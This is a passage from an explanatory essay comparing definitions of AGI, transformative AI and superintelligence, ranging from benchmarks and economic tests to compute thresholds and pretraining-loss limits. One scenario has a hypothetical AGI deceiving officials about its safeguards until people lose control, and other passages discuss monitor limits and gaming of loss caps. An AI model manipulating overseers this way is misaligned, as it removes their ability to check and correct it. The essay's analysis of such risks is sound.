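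Leike and Hutter agree that their contrived machines are unnatural, but they know of no satisfactory definition of a natural machine that would exclude such machines. Requiring a short translation to some standard machine would still leave the standard to be chosen. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes measuring intelligence by decisions across many environments, but rejects using Occam's razor to weight them. But a score over infinitely many environments requires some weighting.

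### Generality relative to a set of tasks

Choosing a reference machine means choosing how much each environment counts. Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, argues that every notion of generality requires a choice like this. Majumdar considers the claim that a system is AGI undefined rather than false unless it specifies a family of tasks, a distribution showing how common each task is, a measure of performance, and a budget for resources such as computing power, time and tools. Average generality is then the expected performance on a task drawn at random from that distribution.

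Majumdar calls "human-level" a "sociological comparison" and argues that it doesn't supply the details, because people differ in education, culture and access to tools, and are themselves competent only on the tasks they have adapted to. This is fair criticism of the phrase on its own, but it has less force against Zhang and colleagues' survey definition, which names a database of tasks, a group of workers and a year.

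Majumdar also proves that a very small change in the distribution of tasks can stop a system from counting as AGI. Suppose AGI requires success on 95% of tasks, and a machine succeeds at all office work but no physical work. The machine is AGI if physical work makes up 5% of the tasks, but not if the share rises to 5.1%. Any definition with a cut-off has borderline cases, and the machine's average success has fallen by only a tenth of a percentage point, so this is less alarming than it sounds. The result is more worrying if every task changes slightly, for example because someone rewords all the questions. A model that had learned the old wording could then go from passing nearly everything to failing nearly everything.

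Majumdar also shows that no computable procedure can correctly certify AGI for every possible system, and that a system cannot reliably certify itself. Majumdar concludes that plans for repeated self-improvement make no sense if they rely on self-certification. Good's intelligence explosion doesn't rely on it, since each machine only has to design a better successor. Testers can also still learn a great deal about a particular system, just as programmers find many software faults despite facing the same theoretical limit.

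### Where humans come back in

Chollet argues that researchers should benchmark general AI against human intelligence and give it starting knowledge similar to that of humans, though he calls human intelligence general only in a limited sense. ARC-AGI uses people to choose the starting knowledge, to confirm that the tasks are solvable and, in ARC-AGI-3, to set a standard for efficiency. Unlike an employment test or an IQ score, ARC-AGI compares how people and machines learn something new, rather than what they already know.

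The shared starting knowledge is supposed to make the comparison fair, but people get theirs from evolution and early childhood, while a machine has to get it from its design or training. A machine that fails a puzzle may be bad at learning, or it may lack the concept of an object. The choice of knowledge also affects who does well. A test designed for bats might assume an innate grasp of echoes, and people would seem slow to learn because they lack it.

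ARC-AGI-3 could do without human players if its designers compared machines with the fewest actions needed to win. But this would be unfair to a newcomer, who has to use some actions to find out the rules. To calculate how many exploratory actions a perfect newcomer would need, the designers would have to decide which rules were likely beforehand. Legg and Hutter face the same choice when they pick a reference machine, which makes some environments count more than others. Using human players avoids the calculation because they bring their own expectations about how games work.

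Universal intelligence comes closest to leaving humans out, since neither its formula nor its scale refers to them. But the scale has no threshold for AGI, and the obvious choice is a typical human's score, which nobody can calculate. A practical version would also need a finite sample of environments, and its designers would probably include the kinds of problems they thought mattered. SAI keeps humans as the level to beat on human tasks. For other tasks it uses utility, which in practice probably means usefulness to people.

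## Defining AI by its economic effects

Several definitions of advanced AI build on the idea that if people pay for something, it is probably useful to them. Some require that AI be able to do most paid work, even if it isn't doing that work yet. Others require that AI has changed the economy, or society more widely, as much as the industrial revolution did. AI might be able to do most paid work for years before the economy looked any different, or it might transform the economy through a few abilities while still being unable to do most jobs.

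### Whether AI could do the work

Under OpenAI's 2018 charter, AGI means "highly autonomous systems" that outperform people at "most economically valuable work". Like Nilsson's employment test, this definition depends on what a machine can do for an employer, not on how its mind compares with a person's. An economic test has the advantage of taking its tasks and weights from what employers already pay for, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues had to choose ten mental domains and decide how much each one counts. A government planning for unemployment or lost tax revenue also needs to know which paid work machines can take over, more than how well a model remembers lists of words.

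As with the employment test, the result can depend on whether one counts tasks or wages, and the charter doesn't specify which. Suppose employers in an economy pay $1,000 a day in wages for 100 tasks. AI outperforms people at 60 of the tasks, but those 60 account for only $400 of the wages. This AI is AGI if one counts tasks, but not if one counts wages. Counting wages seems the more natural reading, since the charter refers to "economically valuable" work.

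Wages are also an imperfect measure of value. A parent who looks after a child does much the same work as a paid nanny, but only the nanny's work appears in the wage figures. The charter's definition also leaves out cost, so a machine could meet it and still be far too expensive for anyone to use.

Another problem is that automation changes prices. Once a machine can do a task cheaply, employers stop paying human wages for it, and the task makes up a smaller share of all paid work. In the table, the price of a task falls by 90% after AI takes it over, and everything else stays the same.

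| Stage | Paid for tasks AI can do | Paid for other tasks | AI's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI can do the first 60 tasks | $400 | $600 | 40% |
| Those tasks become 90% cheaper | $40 | $600 | 6% |
| AI learns more tasks, worth $200 | $240 | $400 | 38% |
| Those also become 90% cheaper | $60 | $400 | 13% |

By the end, AI can do tasks that once accounted for 60% of all wages but now account for only 13% of spending. If prices keep adjusting this way, AI has to take over about 91% of the original work by value before it accounts for half of spending. The 91% figure would be even higher if wages rose for the remaining human tasks, or if people found new things to pay each other for.

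The obvious remedy is to base the test on the jobs of a fixed year. *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Karnofsky 2016), written for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, does this. AI passes its test if it can do the tasks that, in 2016, made up most of the world's full-time jobs or earned more than half of the world's wages. It must work unaided and cost about as much as employing people. An AI that could do most of the jobs would pass even if those jobs earned only 40% of wages.

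Fixing the date also has a drawback, because the old tasks gradually stop representing the economy. Most people worked on farms in 1800, so under a definition based on that year's tasks, tractors and harvesters would already do much of the world's valuable work, but nobody would call them AGI.

### The Remote Labor Index

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) is the closest thing to a direct test of the charter's definition, at least for work done at a computer. It collects 240 projects, most of them from freelancers who had already done them for pay. The projects include architecture, game development, product design and data analysis. Each comes with the client's brief, the files needed to do the work and the finished product. The median project took a person 11.5 hours and cost $200, and the most expensive cost more than $10,000. To stop developers from training on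 the answers, Mazeika and colleagues keep 230 projects private and use only those for scoring.

An AI agent receives the brief and the files and must produce the finished work by itself. Trained evaluators compare the result with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it as the commissioned work. The automation rate is the percentage of projects on which the agent's work is at least as good as the freelancer's. Mazeika and colleagues first tried detailed marking schemes, but found that a design could satisfy every item and still fall below professional standards.

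In October 2025 the best agent had an automation rate of 2.5%, or about six of 230 projects. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reported a rate of 41.3%, or about 95 projects, for the model of that name at high effort. The three other models with scores in the same comparison ranged from 17.9% to 21.3%.

This is very fast progress, but it doesn't mean AI can do 41.3% of all paid work, or even of remote work. Mazeika and colleagues left out physical labour, projects that involve dealing with other people, and work whose results take time to appear, such as improving a website's search ranking. They also left out some work that AI may be good at, such as back-end programming, because evaluators could not easily judge it on their platform. The final set covers 23 of the 64 categories on the freelance site Upwork. The standard is slightly lower than the charter's, because an agent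 only has to equal the freelancer, not outperform them.

The automation rate counts every project equally, so it can differ from the share of work by value. Mazeika and colleagues therefore offer two other measures. One adds up the prices of the projects that an agent completes. The other, "autoflation", is the percentage by which AI reduces the cost of the whole set when a buyer uses the cheapest successful method for each project:

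autoflation = 1 − (total cost using the cheapest method) ÷ (total cost using only people).

Suppose three projects cost $100, $300 and $600 when people do them. An agent completes the first for $10 and the second for $20 but fails the third. Its automation rate is 67%, and it has completed work worth 40% of the total. The three projects now cost $630 instead of $1,000, so autoflation is 37%. Because the human prices stay fixed, completed projects keep their weight after AI makes them cheap, and the standard doesn't shift as AI lowers prices.

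Businesses have changed much more slowly than the index. *Goldman crunches the layoff math*, a Fortune article from December 2026, cites Census Bureau figures showing that a quarter of US businesses use AI. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, published that August, 37% of companies reported some effect of AI on operating profit, the same share as before. Part of the difference is due to timing, since the McKinsey survey came out before Claude Fable 5.2. But the best score on the index also had to rise a long way from 2.5% before AI could replace many freelancers. Even a large rise would not affect company accounts until managers had reorganised work around AI.

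### Transformative AI

Karnofsky's test of jobs and wages is one part of a broader definition. He defined transformative AI as AI that sets off a transition on the scale of the agricultural or industrial revolution, or a larger one. Because this leaves a lot to judgment, he added a more detailed version. AI that passes the test of jobs and wages qualifies, as does AI that could do everything human scientists do in developing some other technology that brings about such a transition. AI also qualifies if it is the main cause of such a transition through surveillance, autonomous weapons or other technology.

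The best argument for this definition is that people need to prepare for the effects of AI, whatever kind of mind produces them. Transformative AI needs no human-like consciousness or emotions, and it may lack many human abilities. Karnofsky's example is a system that reads the scientific literature, forms hypotheses and designs experiments, and so speeds up technology as much as the industrial revolution did. It might be very bad at comforting a friend or running a meeting. Most human-level definitions would exclude this system, although governments would urgently need to respond to it.

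Many people underestimate how large a change Karnofsky had in mind. Luke Muehlhauser, in *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, attributes this to talk of a "fourth industrial revolution", which usually refers to something much smaller. He charted six measures of human power and well-being across recorded history, and the change after the industrial revolution was far larger than the effect of the Black Death or the two world wars. Other writers have changed the definition when repeating it. The *ETAI White Paper* (2024), published at Stanford, wrongly says that Karnofsky's definition requires the transition to take much less time than the earlier revolutions did.

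In *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019) say a single term is used for too many kinds of change. They propose three levels, each requiring the potential for "practically irreversible" change, meaning change that no motivated group could undo with the knowledge and resources available.

| Level | Change that AI could bring about | Historical comparison |
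|---|---|---|
| Narrowly transformative | Irreversible change in one area, such as warfare or education | Nuclear weapons |
| Transformative | Irreversible change in most important aspects of life | Electricity, the internal combustion engine |
| Radically transformative | Change large enough to alter measures of human progress radically | The agricultural and industrial revolutions |

Karnofsky's "transformative AI" is therefore equivalent to Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's "radically transformative" AI. They would call AI as important as electricity "transformative", but it would not meet Karnofsky's definition.

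The lower levels are useful because they draw attention to AI that could permanently change policing or war without affecting much else. But irreversibility alone is a weak test. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone mention that the QWERTY keyboard, patented in 1878, is now almost impossible to replace. It permanently changed typing, yet few people would call it transformative. Someone still has to decide how important an area must be and how much it must change for a technology to count as transformative.

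### Measuring the change by economic growth

Ajeya Cotra, who also worked at Open Philanthropy, quantified the comparison with the industrial revolution. World economic growth rose from about 0.1% a year before 1700 to about 1% after 1850. By analogy, Cotra defines transformative AI as software that makes the world economy grow ten times as fast, assuming people use it everywhere it would be profitable. Growth is now 2% to 3% a year, so it would have to reach 20% to 30%. The economy would then double in about three or four years, instead of 23 to 35.

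*Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) has a similar threshold that is easier to check. It defines explosive growth as a year in which world output exceeds 130% of its highest level in any earlier year. The comparison with the earlier peak excludes recoveries. If a disaster cut output from 100 to 60 and it rebounded to 90 in a year, the economy would have grown by 50% without passing the old peak.

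These versions are more precise because they consider only economic output, which is just one measure of how people live. A government could use AI to end political freedom without increasing output. Under Karnofsky's wording, such a change could count if it were large enough.

Defining AI by its effects also makes it hard to classify a system when it first appears. Karnofsky's scientific route requires a technology that "ultimately becomes widely credited" with driving the transition, and historians could take decades to reach that verdict. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's definition can apply earlier because it requires only that AI have the potential for change, but people must then forecast a system's effects before they can classify it. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone also doubt that any single invention caused the industrial revolution. If AI, robotics and cheap energy together made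 the economy grow ten times as fast, it would be hard to decide how much credit AI deserved.

### Whether growth would come too late

In *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds*, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argues that forecasts should focus on the "point of no return", when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risks from AI, rather than on economic growth. Advances in AI would cause both faster growth and a point of no return, but the two might require different abilities and follow those abilities after different delays, so one could come years before the other.

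In one of his scenarios, a government gathers enough computing power to create a human-level AGI that costs $10,000 per hour of thought. At that price it can't replace many workers; the freelancers in the Remote Labor Index earned about $22 an hour on average. But it predicts people's behavior well, and it persuades officials that its safeguards are adequate and that its critics are paranoid. People lose control of it while the economy grows at its usual rate. In another scenario, rival powers keep their best AI secret, so the economy barely benefits from it.

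Kokotajlo also gives a historical precedent. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, a position that others would have found very hard to reverse, but world growth did not really accelerate until around 1850. The example shows that power can shift decisively without a rise in growth. However, ships and navigation helped Europeans conquer territory, while a different technology, steam power, later helped drive growth. Kokotajlo warns against relying heavily on the analogy.

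Critics could reply that there are many more ways for AI to be useful than ways for it to cause a disaster, so some economic effect should come first. Kokotajlo answers that growth would accelerate only after AI had automated an unusually large share of human tasks, perhaps 30%, and that by then it might already have the few abilities needed to take control. His argument is weaker against the milder claim that some profitable uses would appear early. He agrees that the market value of AI companies would be a much better signal than world output, because investors respond to expected profits before the whole economy changes.

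His argument shows that steady growth is poor evidence of safety. It doesn't show that loss of control will come before growth accelerates, and he says it could come years after. Cotra's condition that people use AI wherever it is profitable answers part of the objection. Under that condition, secret AI would count as transformative if it would greatly increase growth once everyone could use it. But the AGI that costs $10,000 an hour would not count, because few businesses could use it profitably at any stage.

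### How long effects take to appear

AI's economic effects take time even when the technology is neither secret nor too expensive. Sarma and colleagues distinguish between the dates when an AI ability first exists, when people use it widely, and when it measurably changes society. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right.

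The usual precedent is electricity. In US manufacturing, productivity rose across the sector only two to four decades after factories began to adopt it. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone note that technologies of this kind often raise productivity late, after people have improved them and made many complementary inventions. If AI follows the same pattern, a system might not meet a definition based on economic effects until long after its abilities became available.

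Some people expect AI to spread faster than electricity did because a company can deliver software over the internet almost at once, without rewiring buildings. ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months. Sarma and colleagues add that a capable enough AI might help people put it to use, which an electric motor could not do. These are good reasons to expect a shorter delay, but signing up for a chatbot is much easier than redesigning a hospital or an insurance company around one. The slow business figures for 2026 suggest that such redesigns still take years.

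Supporters of ability-based definitions conclude that economic effects are a poor warning, because it may be too late to act once they appear. Defenders of effect-based definitions can answer that an unused ability puts nobody out of work, and that acting on it too early also has drawbacks. Which side is right depends on the decision being made. Sarma and colleagues would let labour and education policy follow observed economic changes, because there is time to adjust. For safety and security, they would look at abilities, because a dangerous ability can do harm before many people have access to it.

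### The AGI clause between Microsoft and OpenAI

When Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in July 2019, OpenAI said it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies", so the companies needed contract terms for deciding when AGI had arrived. Simon Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, points out that the definition in OpenAI's charter was not concrete enough for this.

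The news site The Information reported a more concrete definition in December 2024, from documents that OpenAI had given to investors. Under an undisclosed 2023 agreement, OpenAI would achieve AGI only when its systems had "the ability to generate" the maximum profits to which its earliest investors were entitled, about $100 billion in total.

Some accounts changed this test of ability into a test of results. heise's *General artificial intelligence*, for example, defines AGI as a model that generates at least $100 billion in profit. By that standard AGI was a long way off, since OpenAI was heading for a loss of around $5 billion in 2024. The standard in the documents could have been met as soon as someone showed that a system was capable of earning that much. Accountants can add up past profits, but proving what a system could earn requires a forecast, and the companies might well disagree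 about it.

The $100 billion figure made some sense as a contract term, because it tied the end of Microsoft's rights to the point at which the technology could earn enough to pay the early investors in full. It was a poor definition of AGI. Fletcher and Khan observe that if ordinary income and costs decide the matter, the clause is effectively a time limit, which they put at perhaps ten years. A popular but unremarkable product could eventually earn that much. An AI that could do most human jobs might earn much less if several competitors sold something similar, because competition would push down its price, as it does for automated work.

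The agreement also gave the two companies reasons to prefer different answers on whether AGI had arrived. If OpenAI owed Microsoft 20% of $10 billion in yearly revenue until AGI arrived, each year's delay would be worth $2 billion to Microsoft. Fletcher and Khan warn that such a threshold may reward delay and vagueness about what a system can do, even when the technology has not changed.

On 28 October 2025, Microsoft (2025) announced a new agreement under which an independent expert panel would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. Several terms depended on AGI, though no longer all of them:

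- Microsoft's exclusive rights to OpenAI's technology, and to offer its models to developers through the Azure cloud service, would last until AGI.
- OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI, with the payments spread over a longer period than before.
- Microsoft could use OpenAI's confidential research methods until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first.
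- Microsoft could use OpenAI's models and products through 2032, including any developed after AGI.

The panel made it harder for OpenAI to end the payments simply by announcing AGI. But the companies did not publish the definition that the panel would apply, so outsiders could not tell whether the panel would judge profits, abilities or something else. On 27 February 2026, Microsoft (2026) and OpenAI jointly said that the contractual definition and the process were unchanged, but again did not give the definition.

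Two months later, on 27 April, Microsoft (2026) announced terms that do not mention AGI. OpenAI's payments continue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", at the same percentage but with a cap on the total. *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft* gives the percentage as 20%. Microsoft keeps its licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, but the licence is no longer exclusive. Willison took the wording about technology progress to mean that the AGI clause no longer applied. This is a reasonable reading of the payment terms, but the companies did not say what had happened to Microsoft's rights to confidential research methods. Under the 2025 agreement, those rights could have ended early if the panel verified AGI.

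## Defining AI by how it is built or trained

Two machines that do the same work equally well get the same result on an employment test, even if one is a copy of a human brain and the other is a program that nobody fully understands. Definitions based on how a system works inside or how its developers made it would distinguish between the two. Several of these definitions do not require one machine that can do everything.

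### Bostrom's three forms of superintelligence

Bostrom's 2014 book divides superintelligence into three forms by the source of its advantage over people. A speed superintelligence can do everything a human mind can do, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds that together far outperform any existing mind or organisation across many very general domains. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter in ways that speed does not explain.

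The simplest example of the first form is a fast brain emulation. To make one, engineers would scan a brain in fine detail, reconstruct its network of neurons, and run a model of that network on a computer. They would have to know how the brain's parts behave, but not how those parts together produce thought. An emulation running a million times as fast as a brain would do a thousand years of thinking in just under nine hours.

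An emulation of a typical person is human-level AI almost by construction, but it would fail most job-based definitions, as any one person would. An emulated accountant running at high speed could read every surgical textbook in a morning, but it would still have to practise on patients who heal at the usual rate. Ten thousand emulations of people from different professions could together do most jobs, but the general ability would then belong to the group.

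Unlike Bostrom's 1998 definition, his 2014 one can include groups, even if no member is superhuman at anything, but it sets a standard that no present organisation meets. Bostrom also argues that each form of superintelligence could eventually build the other two, which would make it less important which comes first. This assumes that it is possible to work out how to build a better mind through enough ordinary thinking. Vinge's example of a dog that thinks for a thousand years is a reason to doubt that speed alone will always be enough.

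### Seed AI

Around 2001 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the institute now called MIRI, defined a seed AI as one designed to understand, modify and improve itself repeatedly. A seed AI can start far below human level. Bostrom describes early versions that depend mostly on trial and error and on help from programmers, and later ones that understand their own workings well enough to design new algorithms. The argument for an intelligence explosion requires roughly this kind of machine, which can gain any breadth of ability later.

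The definition of seed AI fits current practice poorly. No model today improves itself in isolation, so the term would apply, if at all, to the whole company developing the model. A model writes code, people choose experiments and buy chips, and together they produce a new model, leaving the old one unchanged.

Most people now talk about recursive self-improvement instead of seed AI. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, describes it as AI models building more powerful versions of themselves without human involvement. Taken literally, this definition would exclude a process in which a manager approves each step without reading it, even though that process might run almost as fast. Landymore reports that Anthropic, whose chief executive Dario Amodei wants a "speed limit" on AI, will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve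 later ones. Because this rule restricts one use of a model, it can be applied without deciding whether the model is a seed AI.

### Strong AI

The philosopher John Searle introduced the term "strong AI" in the 1980 paper *Minds, Brains, and Programs* for the thesis that "the appropriately programmed computer really is a mind", with real understanding. Searle rejected the thesis. He imagined a person who knows no Chinese sitting in a room with a rulebook for matching Chinese questions to Chinese answers. The answers look fluent to people outside, but the person inside understands none of them. Searle concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding. A common reply is that the whole system of person, rulebook and paper understands Chinese, even though the person, as one part of it, does not. Searle answered that the person could memorise the rulebook, do all the work mentally,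 and still understand no Chinese.

Searle's standard does not require breadth. His targets included programs that answered questions about short stories set in restaurants. A program that truly understood only those stories would have proved him wrong, but a machine that did every job in the economy without understanding would not. Later writers, including Kurzweil, used "strong AI" for machines at or above human level, so the phrase now has two meanings, and a machine could fit either one without fitting the other.

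### Services instead of one agent

K. Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for work on nanotechnology, questioned whether advanced AI would be a single system. His 2019 report *Reframing Superintelligence* describes "comprehensive AI services", each of which takes on a limited task, delivers a result and stops. In designing a bridge, one service might turn a survey into a model of the site, a second might propose designs, and a third might check those designs for faults, while people choose among the results. Each service could be far better than any engineer at its own task without having a goal that continues after the task is done.

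The services are comprehensive because one of them develops new services. When no existing service can do a task, people ask for one that can. AI research then speeds up because research services improve the tools for building other services, and no system has to rewrite itself. General ability belongs to the whole collection. Whether the collection counts as human-level AI depends on the wording of the definition, which most authors probably chose without this case in mind. It would meet Zhang and colleagues' survey definition, which is about what machines can do "collectively", but a definition that requires "a machine" or "a system" might exclude it.

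Critics answer that somebody will build agents anyway, because customers will want a single system that can complete a six-month project without making them pass work between services. Events since 2019 support each side in part. Companies now sell broad models that write, program and translate, which is less division of labour than Drexler's report suggests. But much of the use of these models consists of separate copies doing limited tasks, which is close to what he described. Models that work alone for many hours are further from his description.

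### Judging only what a system can do

Morris and colleagues would set all these distinctions aside and judge AI by its capabilities rather than its processes. They argue that AGI does not have to be conscious, or think or understand as people do, and that researchers have no agreed way to test for such qualities. This argument is persuasive against Searle's standard, because an employer or a regulator can observe what a machine does, while nobody has found an observation that would settle the dispute about the Chinese room.

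The principle is less convincing against the other definitions, which concern what a system will do next and who directs it. Two systems with identical scores today may have little in common a year from now if one of them can redesign itself. A collection of services and a single agent might pass the same tests, but people could switch off one faulty service much more easily than an agent that runs everything.

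Testers also cannot measure a model's abilities before it exists, which is when a government or company may want to decide whether to build it. Governments and companies have therefore looked for quantities that a developer can know before or during training.

### Thresholds of training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is presumed to pose "systemic risk", which brings extra duties for its developer. California's 2025 frontier AI law (SB 53) and New York's RAISE Act use a threshold of 10²⁶.

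A common rule of thumb puts training compute at six operations for each parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) and each token (a word or piece of a word) of training text. A model with 100 billion parameters and 20 trillion tokens would need

6 × 10¹¹ × (2 × 10¹³) = 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations.

That is just over the European threshold and about an eighth of the American one. A developer can do this calculation before training starts, and an inspector can check it against the number of chips and how long they ran. These laws use their thresholds only to identify models that deserve a closer look, not to define human-level AI.

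Even for that purpose, 10²⁶ may already be too high. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (机器之心, 5 December 2026) reports a statement by Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, each took fewer than 10²⁶ operations, and many took far fewer. California counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training run, so the legal totals could be higher than McCandlish's. If those totals are also below 10²⁶, some of the most capable models in the world fall outside the state's definition of a frontier model.

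Lowering the threshold would help only for a while, because developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less compute. If the compute needed fell by two-thirds each year, an ability that took 10²⁶ operations would take 10²⁵ a little over two years later.

The thresholds also apply to one model at a time. Training a hundred of Drexler's services with 2 × 10²⁴ operations each would take 2 × 10²⁶ in total, but none would reach even the European threshold. The European Commission can designate a model below the threshold on other grounds, such as its number of users, but it still has to look at each model separately.

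### Pretraining loss

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that developers compare their models by pretraining loss, also called log-perplexity. This measures a result of training instead of what goes into it. Developers train a large language model in two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in an enormous body of text, and pretraining loss measures how badly it predicts at the end of this stage. Reinforcement learning then rewards the model for good work, such as correct solutions to problems.

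*Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains how to calculate log-perplexity. Given the text "I really like", the model assigns a probability to the word that actually comes next, "chocolate". Log-perplexity is the average of the negative natural logarithms of these probabilities over every token in the test text. If a model gave three correct tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.4, the negative logarithms are about 0.69, 1.39 and 0.92, so the log-perplexity is about 1.0. Perplexity is *e* raised to that power, here about 2.7, which means the model's average uncertainty was equivalent to a choice among 2.7 equally likely tokens.

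OpenAI tests its models on its own private code. Its researchers, in a conversation quoted on the web page *GPT 4.5*, call this code a very good test because they know it is not on the internet, so a model cannot have memorised it from there. The log-perplexities below come from overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), and the perplexities are calculated from them.

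| Model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.69 |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.48 |
| Model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics | 0.76 | 2.14 |
| Range where Pachocki expects further transformative abilities | 0.68–0.70 | 1.97–2.01 |

Pachocki argues for the measure on the grounds that most methods for building AI systems only harness an intelligence that comes from a simpler process, training a predictor on a lot of data. Prediction is equivalent to compression, because a good predictor can be used to store likely text in fewer bits. For example, 1,000 tokens of OpenAI's code would take about 1,430 bits at GPT-3.5's loss and about 1,100 bits at a loss of 0.76.

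Earlier research gives this some support. Du, Zeng and colleagues found in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) that models of different sizes with the same pretraining loss did about equally well on a range of tasks. On some tasks, models did no better than guessing until their loss fell below a certain value. But they compared models before reinforcement learning, a stage that has since become much more important.

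### The trend that OpenAI published

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fits two straight lines to OpenAI's data on 13 models since GPT-3.5. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterward, roughly seven times as fast. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would take almost three years at the earlier rate and less than five months at the later one.

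*OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (thezvi, 2026) points out that pretraining differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, nearly three years apart. OpenAI's models improved enormously in those years, but almost all of the improvement came from later stages of training. Someone tracking only pretraining loss would have thought that progress had nearly stopped.

Some people doubt the steep part as well. According to thezvi, the philosopher Toby Ord worries that the curve's shape is a measurement artefact, and OpenAI admits that its test set is small. Newer models have also trained on more code, so a test on code could exaggerate their progress. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov found that among 19 models that anyone can download, perplexity on code correlated strongly with perplexity on web pages and other text. That offers some reassurance about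 testing on code.

Pachocki proposed that developers promise not to cross "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements, until they reach a specified milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. His example is a successor to today's chain-of-thought monitors, which read the reasoning a model writes out before answering. He expects today's monitors to work less well on stronger models.

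### Limits relative to people

Eight days later, Altman and Brockman took up the idea in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes "relative to people". They argue that an AI vastly beyond human understanding "may also be beyond our control", even if it is perfectly aligned (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*). Whatever a system's aims, people cannot check or correct it if they cannot follow what it is doing.

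The limits could rise as safety methods improve and human abilities grow. Chalmers kept the human baseline fixed, but a moving one makes sense for a question about control, since people with better tools can supervise a more capable machine.

But the measure they prefer, perplexity, does not compare models with people. They call it their "closest approximation of model IQ", according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. An IQ score compares a person with other people, with the average set at 100, whereas no value of log-perplexity corresponds to an average adult, a good bookkeeper or the best mathematician alive.

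One could estimate the human value by having people predict tokens. Buck Shlegeris and colleagues did this in 2022 and found that even small language models of the time did better than people. By that standard, AI became superhuman while it still made mistakes in simple arithmetic. People don't normally need to estimate the probability of the next word, and skill at doing so is a poor guide to whether a machine can run a business.

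The alternative is to find the loss at which models start to match people on other tests, but nobody can predict that point from the curve. Pachocki does not know which abilities will appear between 0.68 and 0.70. Yudkowsky, quoted by thezvi, says nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which point on OpenAI's scale. OpenAI has not said where the first limit should be, and Constantin notes that the proposal also does not specify who would check compliance.

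### Kaplan's reply

On 4 December Anthropic's chief science officer published the company's loss curve and an assessment of the proposal. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. Anthropic's data partly support Pachocki. 机器之心 reports that an unreleased model from November had a much lower loss than its predecessors and scored well above Anthropic's best released model on the company's internal index of general ability.

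However, Kaplan finds three drawbacks to basing a limit on loss. First, loss does not account for reinforcement learning. According to 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have nearly the same loss, but GPT-4o scores 127 on Anthropic's index and o1 scores 142.5. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 137, compared with 149 for o3. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

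In Ivanov's data, downloadable models at a fixed perplexity gained 6.9 points a year on a public capability index, while the best downloadable models overall gained 13.3. If the same held for the leading companies, a cap on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress. The share of progress that would continue is uncertain, with an estimated range of 35% to 75%. Companies under a cap would probably also put more effort into the later stages, which would weaken the cap's effect further. Halving the speed of progress might still be worthwhile, as Ivanov says.

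Kaplan's second objection is that developers could easily make their loss look worse. Suppose a developer alters a model so that it assigns 10% of its probability to nonsense at every step. This multiplies the probability of each correct token by 0.9 and adds 0.105 to the log-perplexity, which is more than the difference between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. A model with a true log-perplexity of 0.70 would then score about 0.8, and the developer could remove the alteration after the test. An inspector who looked for this trick would find it, but there are subtler ones. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, agrees that deliberate sabotage would be easy, though he thinks most other plausible measures are even easier to game.

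The third drawback is that a limit on pretraining would encourage companies to do more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce unintended behaviour. 凤凰网科技 reports that Anthropic has thousands of training environments for this stage and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. The limit could therefore make models of a given ability harder to control.

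### Comparing one laboratory with another

A common limit also needs a common scale, but companies divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict the same 1,000-word passage equally well, so that the negative logarithms add up to 1,000 for each. If one company's system splits the passage into 1,300 tokens and the other's into 1,600, the averages are 0.77 and 0.63. The second model seems far better only because the same total is divided by more tokens. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so a simple limit per token would stop Anthropic first.

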